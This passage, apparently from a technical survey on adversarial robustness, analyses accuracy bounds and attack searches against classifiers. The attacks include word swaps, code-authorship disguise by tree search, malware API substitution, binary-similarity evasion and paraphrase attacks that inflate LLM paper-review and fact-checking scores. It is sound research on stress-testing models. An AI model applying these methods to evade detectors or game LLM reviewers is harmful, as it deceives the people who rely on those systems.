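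For the seven inputs, the program maximises

0.30q_a + 0.20q_b + 0.20q_c + 0.10q_d + 0.02q_e + 0.10q_f + 0.08q_g

subject to q_c + q_d ≤ 1, q_e + q_g ≤ 1, and every q between 0 and 1. The solution has q_d = q_e = 0 and the rest equal to 1, and its value is 0.88, as before.

Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the attacker. It assigns a weight to each conflicting set, using the smallest total weight for which the sets containing each v have weights adding up to at least p_v. Weights of 0.30 on {a}, 0.20 on {b}, 0.10 on {f}, 0.20 on {c, d} and 0.08 on {e, g} meet this requirement and total 0.88. The matching attack presents c whenever the original was c or d, and g whenever it was e or g. When c appears, the best guess is spam, which is twice as likely, but that guess is wrong whenever the original was d. No filter can achieve accuracy above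 0.88 against this attack.

The weights also show which examples are not worth defending. Dai and colleagues show that every optimal classifier gives up any example whose total weight exceeds its probability. Here those examples are d, with a weight of 0.20 and a probability of 0.10, and e, with a weight of 0.08 and a probability of 0.02.

Engineers usually train a model by minimising cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes. The cross-entropy loss is −log q when the model gives the correct label a probability of q. The same constraints apply, but the best probabilities are less extreme. For c and d, minimising −0.20 log q_c − 0.10 log q_d with q_c + q_d = 1 gives q_c = 2/3 and q_d = 1/3. For e and g, the best values are 0.2 and 0.8. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the cross-entropy version for two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General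 Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) covers any number of classes and a wide family of convex losses, including cross-entropy.

### Why three classes are harder than two

With two classes, a classifier never needs to randomise to reach the best robust accuracy. Every edge in the conflict graph then joins one class to the other, and a linear program on such a graph has an optimal solution made only of zeros and ones.

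With three classes this can fail. Suppose a mail system sorts messages into spam, work and personal, and there is one example of each, called u, v and w. The attacker can turn u or v into r, u or w into s, and v or w into t. Every pair now conflicts, but no single input is reachable from all three. The constraints are

q_u + q_v ≤ 1, q_u + q_w ≤ 1, q_v + q_w ≤ 1.

A classifier that doesn't randomise can defend only one example, so with equal probabilities its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomising one can toss a coin at r between the labels of u and v, and do the same at s and t with the labels that are possible there. Wherever the attacker moves an example, it gets its correct label half the time, and robust accuracy is 1/2. In general the best value is

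max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2).

The coin helps only if no example has a probability above 1/2. For example, if u has probability 0.6, always answering with u's label is better.

Dai and colleagues give this expression as the optimal loss L*, but it is the accuracy, 1 − L*. For example, if p_u = 1, the classifier only has to recognise u and makes no mistakes, so its loss is 0, but the expression equals 1.

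If all three examples can also become one common input, then q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1 as well. The best value is then max(p_u, p_v, p_w), which is 1/3 when the three are equally likely. The pairwise constraints alone would give 1/2.

The calculated advantage of randomising assumes that the attacker commits to an input before the classifier randomly draws its answer. A spammer who can resend the same message and get a new draw each time will eventually get through.

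The triangle of conflicts also requires that some transformations be irreversible or that the number of steps be limited. If every transformation is reversible and chains can be any length, two reachable sets that overlap must be identical. Three examples that conflict in pairs then have the same reachable set, so randomising does not help.

Finding the best non-randomised classifier for three or more classes means finding the most probable conflict-free set of examples. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The linear program avoids that difficulty but can have a huge number of constraints. One remedy is to keep only the constraints for small sets. Dropping constraints can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is still an upper bound on any classifier's accuracy. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport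 Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, bound the error this introduces and give faster algorithms for the reduced problem.

On photographs, the shortcut of using only pairs seems to lose little. Dai and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At an attack radius of 3, they found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting sets of four, but adding these did not change the answer. At a radius of 4, the calculation took about 3 minutes with pairs alone and nearly 3 hours with triples. With sets of four, it had not finished after a day.

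### How far trained models fall short

Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a robust model may be inaccurate. Distributional loss occurs when inputs with different labels mix within the reachable sets, and no training method can reduce it. Algorithmic loss occurs when the model is too simple, the sample too small or the training poor. The linear program measures the distributional loss, so any further loss in a trained model is algorithmic.

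Dai and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers, with norm balls as the reachable sets. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, to train networks on three classes of handwritten digits (1, 4 and 7) and three classes from CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 images per class. They then attacked the training images themselves, so the comparison measures how well a network can fit examples it has already seen.

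On the photographs, the network's robust accuracy did not get much above 40% at a radius where the best possible value was close to 100%. Random guessing among three classes would give 33%. Earlier work on two classes had found a much smaller gap between the achieved and best possible robust accuracy.

Models that come with a certificate also fell short on the full ten-class problems. In each of these cases, the calculated limit was 100%.

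| Images | L₂ radius | Best certified model, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.52 | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.0 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.0 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.0 | 20% |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact figures will have changed. The limits of 100% are unsurprising because two balls of radius ε overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart, and the average distance from a CIFAR-10 photograph to the nearest one of another class was between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. At a radius of 2, the centres would have to be within 4 of each other, and almost no photographs of different classes are that close.

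The size of the gap is uncertain, mainly because the limit applies to a finite collection of images, and the classifier that reaches it may have memorised them. More images reveal more conflicts, so the unavoidable error for the three digits at a radius of 3 rose from 8.8% with 1,000 images per class to 11.0% with the whole training set. Bhagoji and colleagues used artificial data whose true distribution they knew, and found that the error calculated from a sample was too low, by a margin that grew with the number of dimensions. So a limit of 100% does not mean that a perfectly robust classifier for new photographs exists, and part of the measured gap may be impossible to close. But the networks in these tests were failing on their own training images, and the limit is exact for those images.

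The causes remain unclear. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks may be unable to represent the best classifier, or that training fails to find it. Larger networks helped only at the smallest radius tested. Removing the examples that even the optimal classifier could not reliably get right raised the error on the photographs from 57% to 64% at a radius of 3.

Bhagoji and colleagues had more success by training on the optimal probabilities instead of the usual all-or-nothing labels. On pictures of clothing, at a radius of 5, this reduced the cross-entropy on attacked training images from 0.451 to 0.419, close to the best possible value of 0.401. They also found that the gap from the best possible value was much larger for the number of mistakes than for cross-entropy. Minimising cross-entropy as a substitute for mistakes therefore seems to explain only part of the shortfall.

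None of these measurements involves a relational adversary, though the method would allow one because it requires only a reachable set for each example. Bhagoji and colleagues prove their result for any nonempty set and chose norm balls only to allow comparison with other work. Checking whether two reachable sets overlap takes one distance calculation for balls but may take a long search for an arbitrary relation.

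For some relations, conflicts are easy to find. Suppose attackers can add API calls to malware and replace any call with others from the same group of equivalents, while developers of harmless software change nothing. A malware program then conflicts with a harmless one exactly when the harmless one uses at least one call from every group that the malware uses. The data set Wang and colleagues used for their malware detector has 19,000 programs of each kind, which makes 361 million pairs, and an ordinary computer can check them all. They did not run this calculation. It would show how much accuracy any detector must lose on those programs with each added transformation, before any training.

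## How attackers search for a transformation that changes the prediction

The accuracy limits in the previous section assume an attacker who always finds the worst member of the reachable set. A real attacker has to search for it and can't check all 95 trillion versions of a 20-word message, so attackers use shortcuts. Which shortcut works depends on the relation.

### How hard the search can be

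Wang and colleagues prove that finding the member of T(x) with the highest loss is PSPACE-hard when inputs consist of d zeros and ones and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and most researchers believe it is larger. A fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

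The proof starts from finite automata, machines that read a string letter by letter, changing state as they go, and accept or reject it at the end. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that deciding whether all the machines in a given list accept some common string is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is PSPACE-hard and also in PSPACE. To turn this problem into an attack, the proof uses an input x that records the current state of every machine. Each letter of the alphabet becomes a transformation that moves every machine to its next state. The classifier is right about every input except those in which all the machines are in accepting states. An attacker who begins with every machine in its starting state can therefore fool the classifier exactly when some string makes all of them accept.

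Ten machines with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, but their rules fit on a page. The hardness result depends on this gap between short rules and a huge graph. An attacker who has a full list of inputs and arrows can search it easily by starting at x, following every arrow, and marking each new input until there are no more. This takes time proportional to the length of the list. But for the malware detector, whose inputs are 22,761 zeros and ones, the list would have 2^22,761 inputs.

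Long chains also make the search harder, and in the automata example even the shortest successful chain can be enormously long. With synonym swaps or API substitutions, every reachable input is a modest number of steps away, so anyone can check a successful chain quickly, and finding one is in NP. Wang and colleagues note that the corresponding problem for norm balls is NP-hard, and suggest that relational attacks belong to a harder class. That seems right for relations in general, but not for the ones in their malware experiments.

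The search is even harder if inputs can be strings of any length. Suppose the attacker has a finite list of rewrite rules, each of which replaces one short piece of text with another. No algorithm can decide, for every such list and every pair of strings, whether the rules lead from the first string to the second. Emil Post and Andrey Markov independently proved this in 1947 for rules that work in both directions, where the question is known as the word problem. It holds because a string can record a computer's whole memory, and each rule can carry out one step of a program. An algorithm that could decide whether the rules lead to a string that means "finished" could therefore decide whether the program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can do for every program.

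When T(x) is infinite, an attacker can still try all chains of one step, then all chains of two steps, and so on, and will eventually find an input that fools the classifier if one is reachable. But a defender who runs the same search on a classifier with no reachable errors may never learn that it is safe. The defender's search can finish if no rule makes the string longer, or if the detector refuses files above a certain size, because T(x) is then finite.

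These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every relation and classifier, but an attacker needs only one error, and the classifiers in the experiments below made many.

### Trying every setting

When a few numbers describe the transformation, an attacker can try a grid of values. The image attack by Engstrom and colleagues varies a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and an angle of rotation. Five values for each shift and 31 for the angle give the 775 combinations mentioned earlier. The team compared this grid with two searches that need less computation. One starts from random settings and follows the network's gradient for 200 steps to increase the loss. The other tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The table gives accuracy under each search.

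| Images and network | No attack | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten digits, trained against small pixel changes | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

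A weak search can overstate robustness. In the second row, an evaluator who used only gradients would report a robust accuracy of 81%, when the true figure is at most 1.2%. Ten random guesses work better than the gradient in every row, even though they need no access to the network's parameters.

Gradient searches reliably find near-worst inputs among small pixel changes, but not among shifts and rotations. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the shift and the angle, and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. For digits there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network also tend to lie in several separate ranges.

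Searching the parameters together also matters. On CIFAR-10, the worst shift alone left 66% accuracy and the worst rotation alone left 25%, but the worst combination left under 3%. To check whether the networks failed only because rotation pushes the corners of the picture out of view, the team added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture and retrained the networks. Accuracy was still 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

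A grid can miss settings between its points that cause errors. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested this on some of its networks by increasing the grid from 775 settings to 7,500, and accuracy was only slightly lower. It also confirmed that the grid finds more errors than gradient searches do. This ranking is more likely than the 2019 accuracy figures to hold for newer networks, because it comes from having only three parameters and an uneven loss, but that is a guess until someone repeats the comparison.

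Grid search becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Adding changes of size and slant, with ten values each, would raise the number of combinations per image from 775 to 77,500. In text, each word is a separate parameter.

### Replacing one word at a time

Most attacks that swap words have three parts. The first proposes replacements for each word, usually from a thesaurus, a table of words that occur in similar contexts, or a language model's predictions of what could fill the gap. The second filters out replacements that break the grammar or seem to change the meaning. The third searches the remaining replacements.

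The usual search is greedy. The attacker first ranks the words by how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls when each is deleted. Starting with the highest-ranked word, the attacker then tries each replacement and keeps the one that lowers the score most, stopping as soon as the predicted label changes. For the 20-word message with five choices per word, this takes one query for the original, 20 for the deletions and at most 80 for the replacements, for a maximum of 101.

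If the score is a sum with one term for each word, the greedy search finds the same worst version with 101 queries as a full search does with 95 trillion, because the best choice at one position does not depend on the others. The greedy search can fail when words interact. Suppose a filter marks a message as spam if it contains "free" or "prize", and returns the same score whether it finds one of them or both. Replacing either word alone does not change the score, so the greedy search has no basis for keeping the first replacement, although replacing both would get the message through. An attacker can reduce this problem by keeping several partly altered versions at once, but this takes more queries.

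In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. A paper is too long to search word by word, so the attack first obtains the model's review of the unaltered paper. It then edits only the passages whose wording recurs in the review, on the assumption that the model focused on them. The team combined this way of choosing passages with existing attacks that alter characters, words or the style of whole sentences, including the word-replacement attacks TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

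They report that such edits can distort the model's assessments. But they count an attack as successful if the paper's total score across eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, rises by at least one point. That is a small rise in a total of eight scores, so a high success rate would not show that a bad paper could pass as a good one.

### Looking several edits ahead

Greedy search is less suited to source code. Quiring and colleagues point out that a single edit often leaves an authorship model's score unchanged, so a method that looks only one step ahead has no basis for choosing the next edit. As with malware, the attacker can't work backwards from the model's features to a program, and one edit, such as moving a variable's declaration, changes many features at once.

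Their attack borrows Monte Carlo tree search from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is one of 36 kinds of edit. The search repeats four steps:

1. Walk down the tree from the current version to a node it has not yet evaluated, balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has hardly tried.
2. From that node, generate several random sequences of up to five edits, and query the model on the resulting programs.
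3. Add these versions to the tree.
4. Pass the scores back up to every node on the path, so that each node records how well the versions below it did.

After a fixed number of repetitions, the attack applies whichever first edit has the best average score and repeats the search from there. It can therefore choose an edit that achieves nothing by itself but makes a useful change possible two or three edits later. This black-box attack needs the model's scores for every author, not just its final answer.

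In most cases the attack added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74 lines. In one of the two authorship models, these edits usually altered about half of the features, which helps explain why such small edits had large effects.

Imitating a particular programmer was harder than hiding the real author. The imitation rates of 77% and 81% given earlier come from tests on all 380 ordered pairs among 20 programmers. In these tests, the attacker had two samples of the target's code and could copy habits such as variable names. Without those samples, imitation still succeeded 71% of the time against one authorship model and 69% against the other.

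The main drawback is speed. The attacker must parse and rewrite real code for every simulated edit, and the full-strength version run by Wang and colleagues searches up to 25 edits deep, with 50 random sequences per node. Someone disguising a single program can tolerate the delay, but it is a serious obstacle for a defender who wants to run the attack on every training example.

### Splitting up the relation and using gradients

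For malware, Wang and colleagues wrote two faster search algorithms that work directly on the detector's list of zeros and ones. Their attacker can add API calls and replace calls with equivalent ones.

The first search, GreedyByGroup, divides the relation into parts and attacks each separately. Here the parts are the nearly 2,000 groups of equivalent API calls. For each group, it finds the combination of calls that raises the detector's loss most while the rest of the program stays unchanged. It then merges the choices from all the groups and repeats the procedure, starting from the merged program.

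About 1,500 of the groups contain two calls. Each pair allows three combinations (the first call, the second, or both), so together they allow up to 3^1,500 versions of a program. Handling one pair at a time takes about 4,500 evaluations. But a group of k calls has 2^k − 1 combinations, so the largest group, with 23 calls, has 8,388,607. As with greedy word replacement, the best choice for one group may also depend on the choices for others, and repeating the procedure only partly corrects this.

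The second search, GreedyByGrad, estimates the effect of every available transformation from a single gradient calculation. If g_i is the rate at which the loss rises with the i-th entry, the estimated effect of the arrow x → z is

c(x, z) = sum over i of g_i · (z_i − x_i).

Suppose the attacker considers replacing call B with call C, and the gradient is −0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. Removing B changes its entry by −1, which contributes 0.2, and adding C contributes 0.1, so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.3. The search applies the m transformations with the largest positive estimates, calculates a new gradient, and repeats this K times.

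The estimate can be badly wrong because a call is either present or absent. The gradient measures the slope at the current value, but adding a call moves its entry all the way from 0 to 1. If the loss followed the curve 4s(1 − s) as the entry s rose from 0 to 1, the estimated effect would be 4 and the actual effect would be zero. Working in several smaller rounds and recomputing the gradient each time guards against some of these errors.

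Wang and colleagues combined their two searches with an older attack that only adds calls, and counted a success if any of the three worked. With ten rounds of ten changes, the combined attack raised the share of malware that an undefended detector missed from 6.2% to 100%. Combining searches is good practice because each extra search can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true robust accuracy. Against a detector already trained on gradient-based attacks, most of the successful evasions came from the slower GreedyByGroup.

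### Attacks on compiled code

The most extensive recent test on programs is *Fool Me If You Can*, which tests six models that compare compiled code. Analysts use such models to find known malware or copied code. The paper's system, ASMFooler, applies eight kinds of behaviour-preserving transformation, and produced 9,565 variants of 620 compiled programs for the test.

Such a model can make two kinds of error, and the team used a different attack to cause each. A false negative occurs when the model fails to recognise a transformed function as equivalent to the original. To cause false negatives, the team applied the transformations without searching for the most damaging version. The table shows recall, the share of equivalent pairs that a model recognises, before and after two of the transformations. The first rewrites instructions in place, for instance by swapping registers, and the second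 reorders blocks of code.

| Model | Main information it uses | Rewriting in place | Reordering blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Graph of the function's possible paths | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | Graph of the function's possible paths | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | Random walks along those paths | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | Individual instructions | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
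| Trex | Short traces of execution | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
| BinShot | Sequence of instructions | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot was the best of the six on unaltered code and by far the worst after reordering. It has no information about how the blocks connect, so moving them makes the function look new. Control-flow flattening reverses the ranking. It replaces a function's branches and loops with one large switch, which destroys the graph. Recall fell by 67 percentage points for Genius and 61 for Gemini, whereas BinShot held up comparatively well. An attacker who knows what kind of information a model uses can therefore often choose a damaging transformation without much searching. The team did not look for the worst variant, so a determined attacker could probably push recall even lower.

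A false positive occurs when the model classifies two different functions as similar. Causing one requires a search, because a random change is unlikely to make one function resemble another. The attack greedily inserts instructions that never run, each time choosing the one that raises the similarity score most from a sample of instructions typical of the target function. It stops when the model classifies the two functions as similar.

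This false-positive attack produced the study's most striking figures, a success rate of up to 100% with 14.75 added instructions on average, in tests on a single model, BinShot, with ten target functions. Success ranged from 61% to 98% depending on the target when the attacker could add at most 20 instructions, and from 99% to 100% with a limit of 100. These figures do not measure how often the eight transformations hide a function from the six models.

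The team then tried the altered functions on the other five models, without adapting the attack. Genius and SAFE were right more than 90% of the time for every target. Asm2Vec fell to 56% on one target and Trex to 68% on another, but both did much better on most other targets. *Fool Me If You Can* describes the transfer between models as strong, particularly between those with similar designs, but these results look uneven.

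### Letting a language model propose the rewrites

In all the searches described so far, the attacker has a list of transformations. An attacker can also work without such a list by asking a language model to rephrase a text. The reachable set is then every text that the model can produce and the attacker's filter accepts.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) uses this approach against language models that score scientific papers. The attack changes only the abstract. In each round, one model writes eight paraphrases of it, and the reviewing model scores the paper eight times with each version. The first model then uses the paraphrases and their average scores as examples for writing new ones meant to score higher. After 32 rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring version. This takes about 2,048 reviews, compared with roughly 250,000 model evaluations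 for a well-known attack that searches for strings of characters to add to a prompt.

The filter rejects a paraphrase if its automatically measured similarity to the original is below 0.85, or if it is much less predictable to a language model than the original. It compares each paraphrase with the original abstract rather than the previous version, so small changes of meaning can't accumulate from round to round as they could under closure. The reachable set therefore behaves more like a ball around the original, with similarity in place of distance.

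The tests used 128 rejected papers for each of five conferences, all with low initial scores, and three reviewing models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4. On the 1-to-6 NeurIPS scale, the original papers averaged 2.3. Ordinary paraphrasing raised the average to 2.5, and the attack raised it to between 2.9 and 4.8, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. On the 1-to-8 AAAI scale, the corresponding averages were 3.0, 3.5 and between 4.4 and 5.7. Three human judges rated the attack's abstracts about as faithful to the originals as ordinary paraphrases.

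Some of this gain may be luck. A model's review scores vary from run to run, so an attacker who picks the best of more than 250 paraphrases will tend to pick one that scored well by chance. Averaging eight scores reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Scores from models that weren't used in the search are more convincing evidence. When Kaneko showed the winning abstracts to a different model, the average score across conferences was between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the originals. With the model used in the search, it was between 4.2 and 4.5. The gain is therefore smaller with a different model but still real, so keeping the reviewing model secret gives only partial protection. All three reviewing models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

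In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) relax the requirement further. Their attack has a small language model rewrite a claim using a propaganda technique, such as vague wording, slogans or appeals to popularity. The rewrite need not mean exactly the same as the original, but it must not change whether the claim is true. Of 23 techniques, the team kept the 15 that usually met this condition.

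They compare two attackers. One picks a technique at random, and the other queries the fact-checker with all 15 versions and uses the most damaging one. The table shows one fact-checking model's accuracy on 6,666 short claims, half of them true, first with the claim alone and then with the correct evidence supplied.

| Change to the claim | Claim alone | With correct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 94.3% |
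| Synonyms | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 75.7% | 91.2% |
| Persuasive rewrite, random technique | 68.2% | 76.4% |
| Persuasive rewrite, worst of 15 | 4.3% | 16.4% |

Two larger models and a second collection of claims gave similar patterns. The large effect in the last row can't be compared fairly with the rows for synonyms and paraphrases, because those attacks had only one attempt per claim. If an attacker could choose the worst of 15 ordinary paraphrases, and the model had an independent 91.2% chance of classifying each one correctly, accuracy with evidence would be 0.912^15, or about 25%. The real figure would be higher, since some claims are easier to get wrong than others, but probably far below 91%. When each attack gets one attempt, persuasion still reduces accuracy with evidence by 18 points, compared with 10 for synonyms and 3 for paraphrases.

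Someone spreading false claims would also not want most of that damage. With evidence available, a random persuasive rewrite made the model accept 7% of the false claims it had rejected, but also made it reject 39% of the true claims it had accepted. An attacker who could test all 15 versions could get the model to accept 76% of the false claims. On the second collection, where claims are longer and come with more evidence, the figure was 43%.

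Supplying the correct evidence makes the fact-checker's job easier than it is in practice, where it must find the evidence itself. Rewriting the claim also makes the evidence harder to find. Leite and colleagues measured how much of the right evidence appeared among the first five search results. With a standard keyword search, the share fell by 17 percentage points for a technique chosen at random and almost to zero for the most damaging one. Vague wording did the most harm, because replacing "50 days" with "approximately one and a half months" removes the words the search would match.

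Some of the worst-case successes may not be valid attacks. In a sample that people checked, fewer than 1.5% of the rewrites under the 15 techniques had turned a true claim false or a false one true. But if the rate were 1.5% for each rewrite, about a fifth of claims would have at least one such rewrite among their 15. The fact-checker would be right to change its answer on these rewrites, and an attacker looking for changed answers would tend to select them. Whenever a relation mistakenly includes a few transformations that change the meaning, a more thorough search is more likely to produce a result that depends on one of them.

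## How to tell whether a transformation preserves meaning

An attack is valid only if the true label survives the rewriting, so someone has to check the label for every rewrite a relation allows. Researchers usually ask whether the meaning stays the same and infer that the label does too, but either can change without the other. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. Changing "a boring film" to "a boring book" changes the meaning, but the review is still negative.

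The gap also matters for programs. Quiring and colleagues attacked authorship models with edits that don't change a program's behaviour, but the label in that task is the programmer's name. Wang and colleagues assume that the edits affect only generic features and leave each programmer's signature intact, so the name still applies. Running the program can't confirm this assumption. In malware detection, the label depends on what the program does, so checking its behaviour is enough.

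### Programs: the same output for every input

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) calls two programs functionally equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Mergesort and insertion sort are equivalent in this sense, although one is usually much faster. If p₀ is equivalent to p₁ and p₁ to p₂, then p₀ is equivalent to p₂, so a designer who proves that each individual transformation preserves equivalence has also proved it for any chain of them.

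No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program P and any input w. Let Q be a program that ignores its input, runs P on w, and then prints 0. Let Z be a program that prints 0 immediately. Q and Z are equivalent exactly when P stops on w. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

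A designer can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent, and can also prove a rewriting rule safe once and then use it wherever its conditions hold. Most mistakes come from getting those conditions wrong.

On common desktop processors, for example, the instructions `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` both put zero in the register `rax`. But `xor` also changes the processor's flags, which are single bits that record facts about a recent result, and `mov` doesn't. Suppose a program compares a number with 5, sets `rax` to zero, and then jumps if the number was equal to 5. The program works correctly with `mov`, but `xor` always turns on the flag for "equal", so the program jumps every time. Replacing `mov` with `xor` is safe only if nothing reads the old flags before another instruction overwrites them.

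Transformations of ordinary source code can also change its meaning. The usual way to turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop is to move the counter's increment to the end of the loop body. If the body contains a `continue` statement, which skips to the next round, the new loop can skip the increment and run forever. Function in-lining replaces a call with the function's code. If `twice(n)` returns `n + n`, careless in-lining turns `twice(read())` into `read() + read()`, which reads two numbers instead of one.

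Wang and colleagues, whose groups of equivalent API calls came from experts, name the automatic detection of meaning-preserving transformations as future work.

### Tests, and published rules that fail

When a proof is too much work, engineers run the original and transformed programs on sample inputs. This shows only that the programs agree on the inputs tried, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out. For example, a Java program that squares a whole number stored in 32 bits agrees with a 64-bit rewrite on every input from 0 to 46,340. At 46,341, the square no longer fits in 32 bits, and the original program returns −2,147,479,015.

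Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked whether published transformations preserve meaning. They found 28 publications that used a total of 94 supposedly meaning-preserving transformations. They took working code for 39 of these from four publications, applied it to C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 rewritten functions for each transformation. For 23 of the 39, at least one rewrite changed what the code did.

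The 59% is the share of transformations that produced at least one faulty rewrite, so the share of rewritten programs that were wrong may be lower. Some faults may also have appeared only because the test code differed from the code the tools were designed for. For example, one of the four publications is the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues, who designed their tool for short competition programs. The other 16 transformations may still be faulty. A transformation that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and some of the 16 applied to only a handful of functions in the test data. This is a good reason to distrust any robustness figure that relies on unchecked transformation code.

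### Asking a language model about two programs

A language model can compare two programs in seconds, so it is tempting to use one instead of a proof. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on human-written solutions to programming contest problems. It treated two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one did.

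Several small models gave the same answer almost every time. For example, Mistral-7B recognised all the equivalent pairs written in one language but only 2% to 3% of the different ones, because it nearly always answered "same". On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score about 50%, the same as random guessing.

The best of the nine models, o4-mini, was right on 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of different pairs when both programs were in the same language. It did much worse on hard problems. At the easiest level, it called 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of different pairs "same", compared with 54.2% and 33.3% at the hardest. If half of all pairs are equivalent, a "same" verdict is right 94% of the time at the easiest level and 62% at the hardest. The model also gave inconsistent answers across three identical runs on 18% of 900 pairs.

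When two programs differed in meaning, o4-mini was more likely to answer "same" if they had a similar structure. This is a serious weakness for judging transformations, because a faulty transformation usually produces a program that closely resembles the original.

Sun and colleagues then gave 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong to two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models failed on 24 of them. But the labels depend on contest tests, which can miss errors, and when the team examined 72 of the 81 failures in detail, it traced 17 to problems with the labels. The models may therefore have been right on some of the 24.

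A verdict is easier to trust if the model also has to supply a proof that a computer can check. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked five models for such proofs. Their format uses relational Hoare logic, a set of rules for reasoning about two programs at once. Each step makes a claim of the form

C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′,

where C is a piece of the first program and D a piece of the second. The claim is that if the values in the two programs satisfy condition Φ when C and D start, then either both pieces run forever or both stop with values that satisfy Φ′. If the next pair of pieces has a claim that starts from Φ′, the two claims join into one about the longer pieces, and so on until a single claim covers both programs. For a loop, the model has to find a condition that holds at the start of every round.

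One of their examples shows why a checked proof is useful even when the model's verdict is correct. Two programs draw a row of a fractal image. The original resets its variables x and y to zero at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. When Claude Opus 5.5 explained its answer in ordinary prose, it correctly called the programs equivalent but falsely claimed that x and y match across the two programs at the start of every round of the outer loop. In a sample run, at the start of the second round, they are (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version. In the proof format, the checker rejects that claim, and Opus went on to find a correct condition with separate cases for the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row.

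The table gives the results on 200 pairs of small programs. A proof could leave some claims as assumptions, which an automatic solver then checked. The last column gives the share of the code that these assumptions covered.

| Model | Correct verdict | Accepted proof, no feedback | Code left to the solver in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 30% |
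| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94% |

The verdicts are weak evidence because all 200 pairs were equivalent, so always answering "equivalent" would score 100%. The proofs are better evidence, though the solver did nearly all the proving in the last two rows. When the checker reported errors to the models, overall acceptance rose from 56.4% to about 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. The solver checks only a limited number of loop iterations, so an accepted proof may miss a difference that appears in a later one.

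The team also had each model judge individual claims from its own proofs. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, or 6.6%. That error rate is low for ordinary use, but an attacker who submits 20 false claims, each with an independent 6.6% chance of being accepted, will get at least one accepted 74% of the time. For programs, the strongest models of late 2026 therefore seem useful for finding proofs, but it makes sense to have something else check them.

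### Text: what readers accept

Text can't be tested by running it, so the only standard is what readers think. Morris and colleagues list four things that an attack on text may need to preserve, depending on its purpose: the meaning, the grammar, most of the characters, and the appearance of being unaltered. A student who disguises a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar. An illegal copy of a book doesn't need to look unaltered, just as the pirated boxing match didn't.

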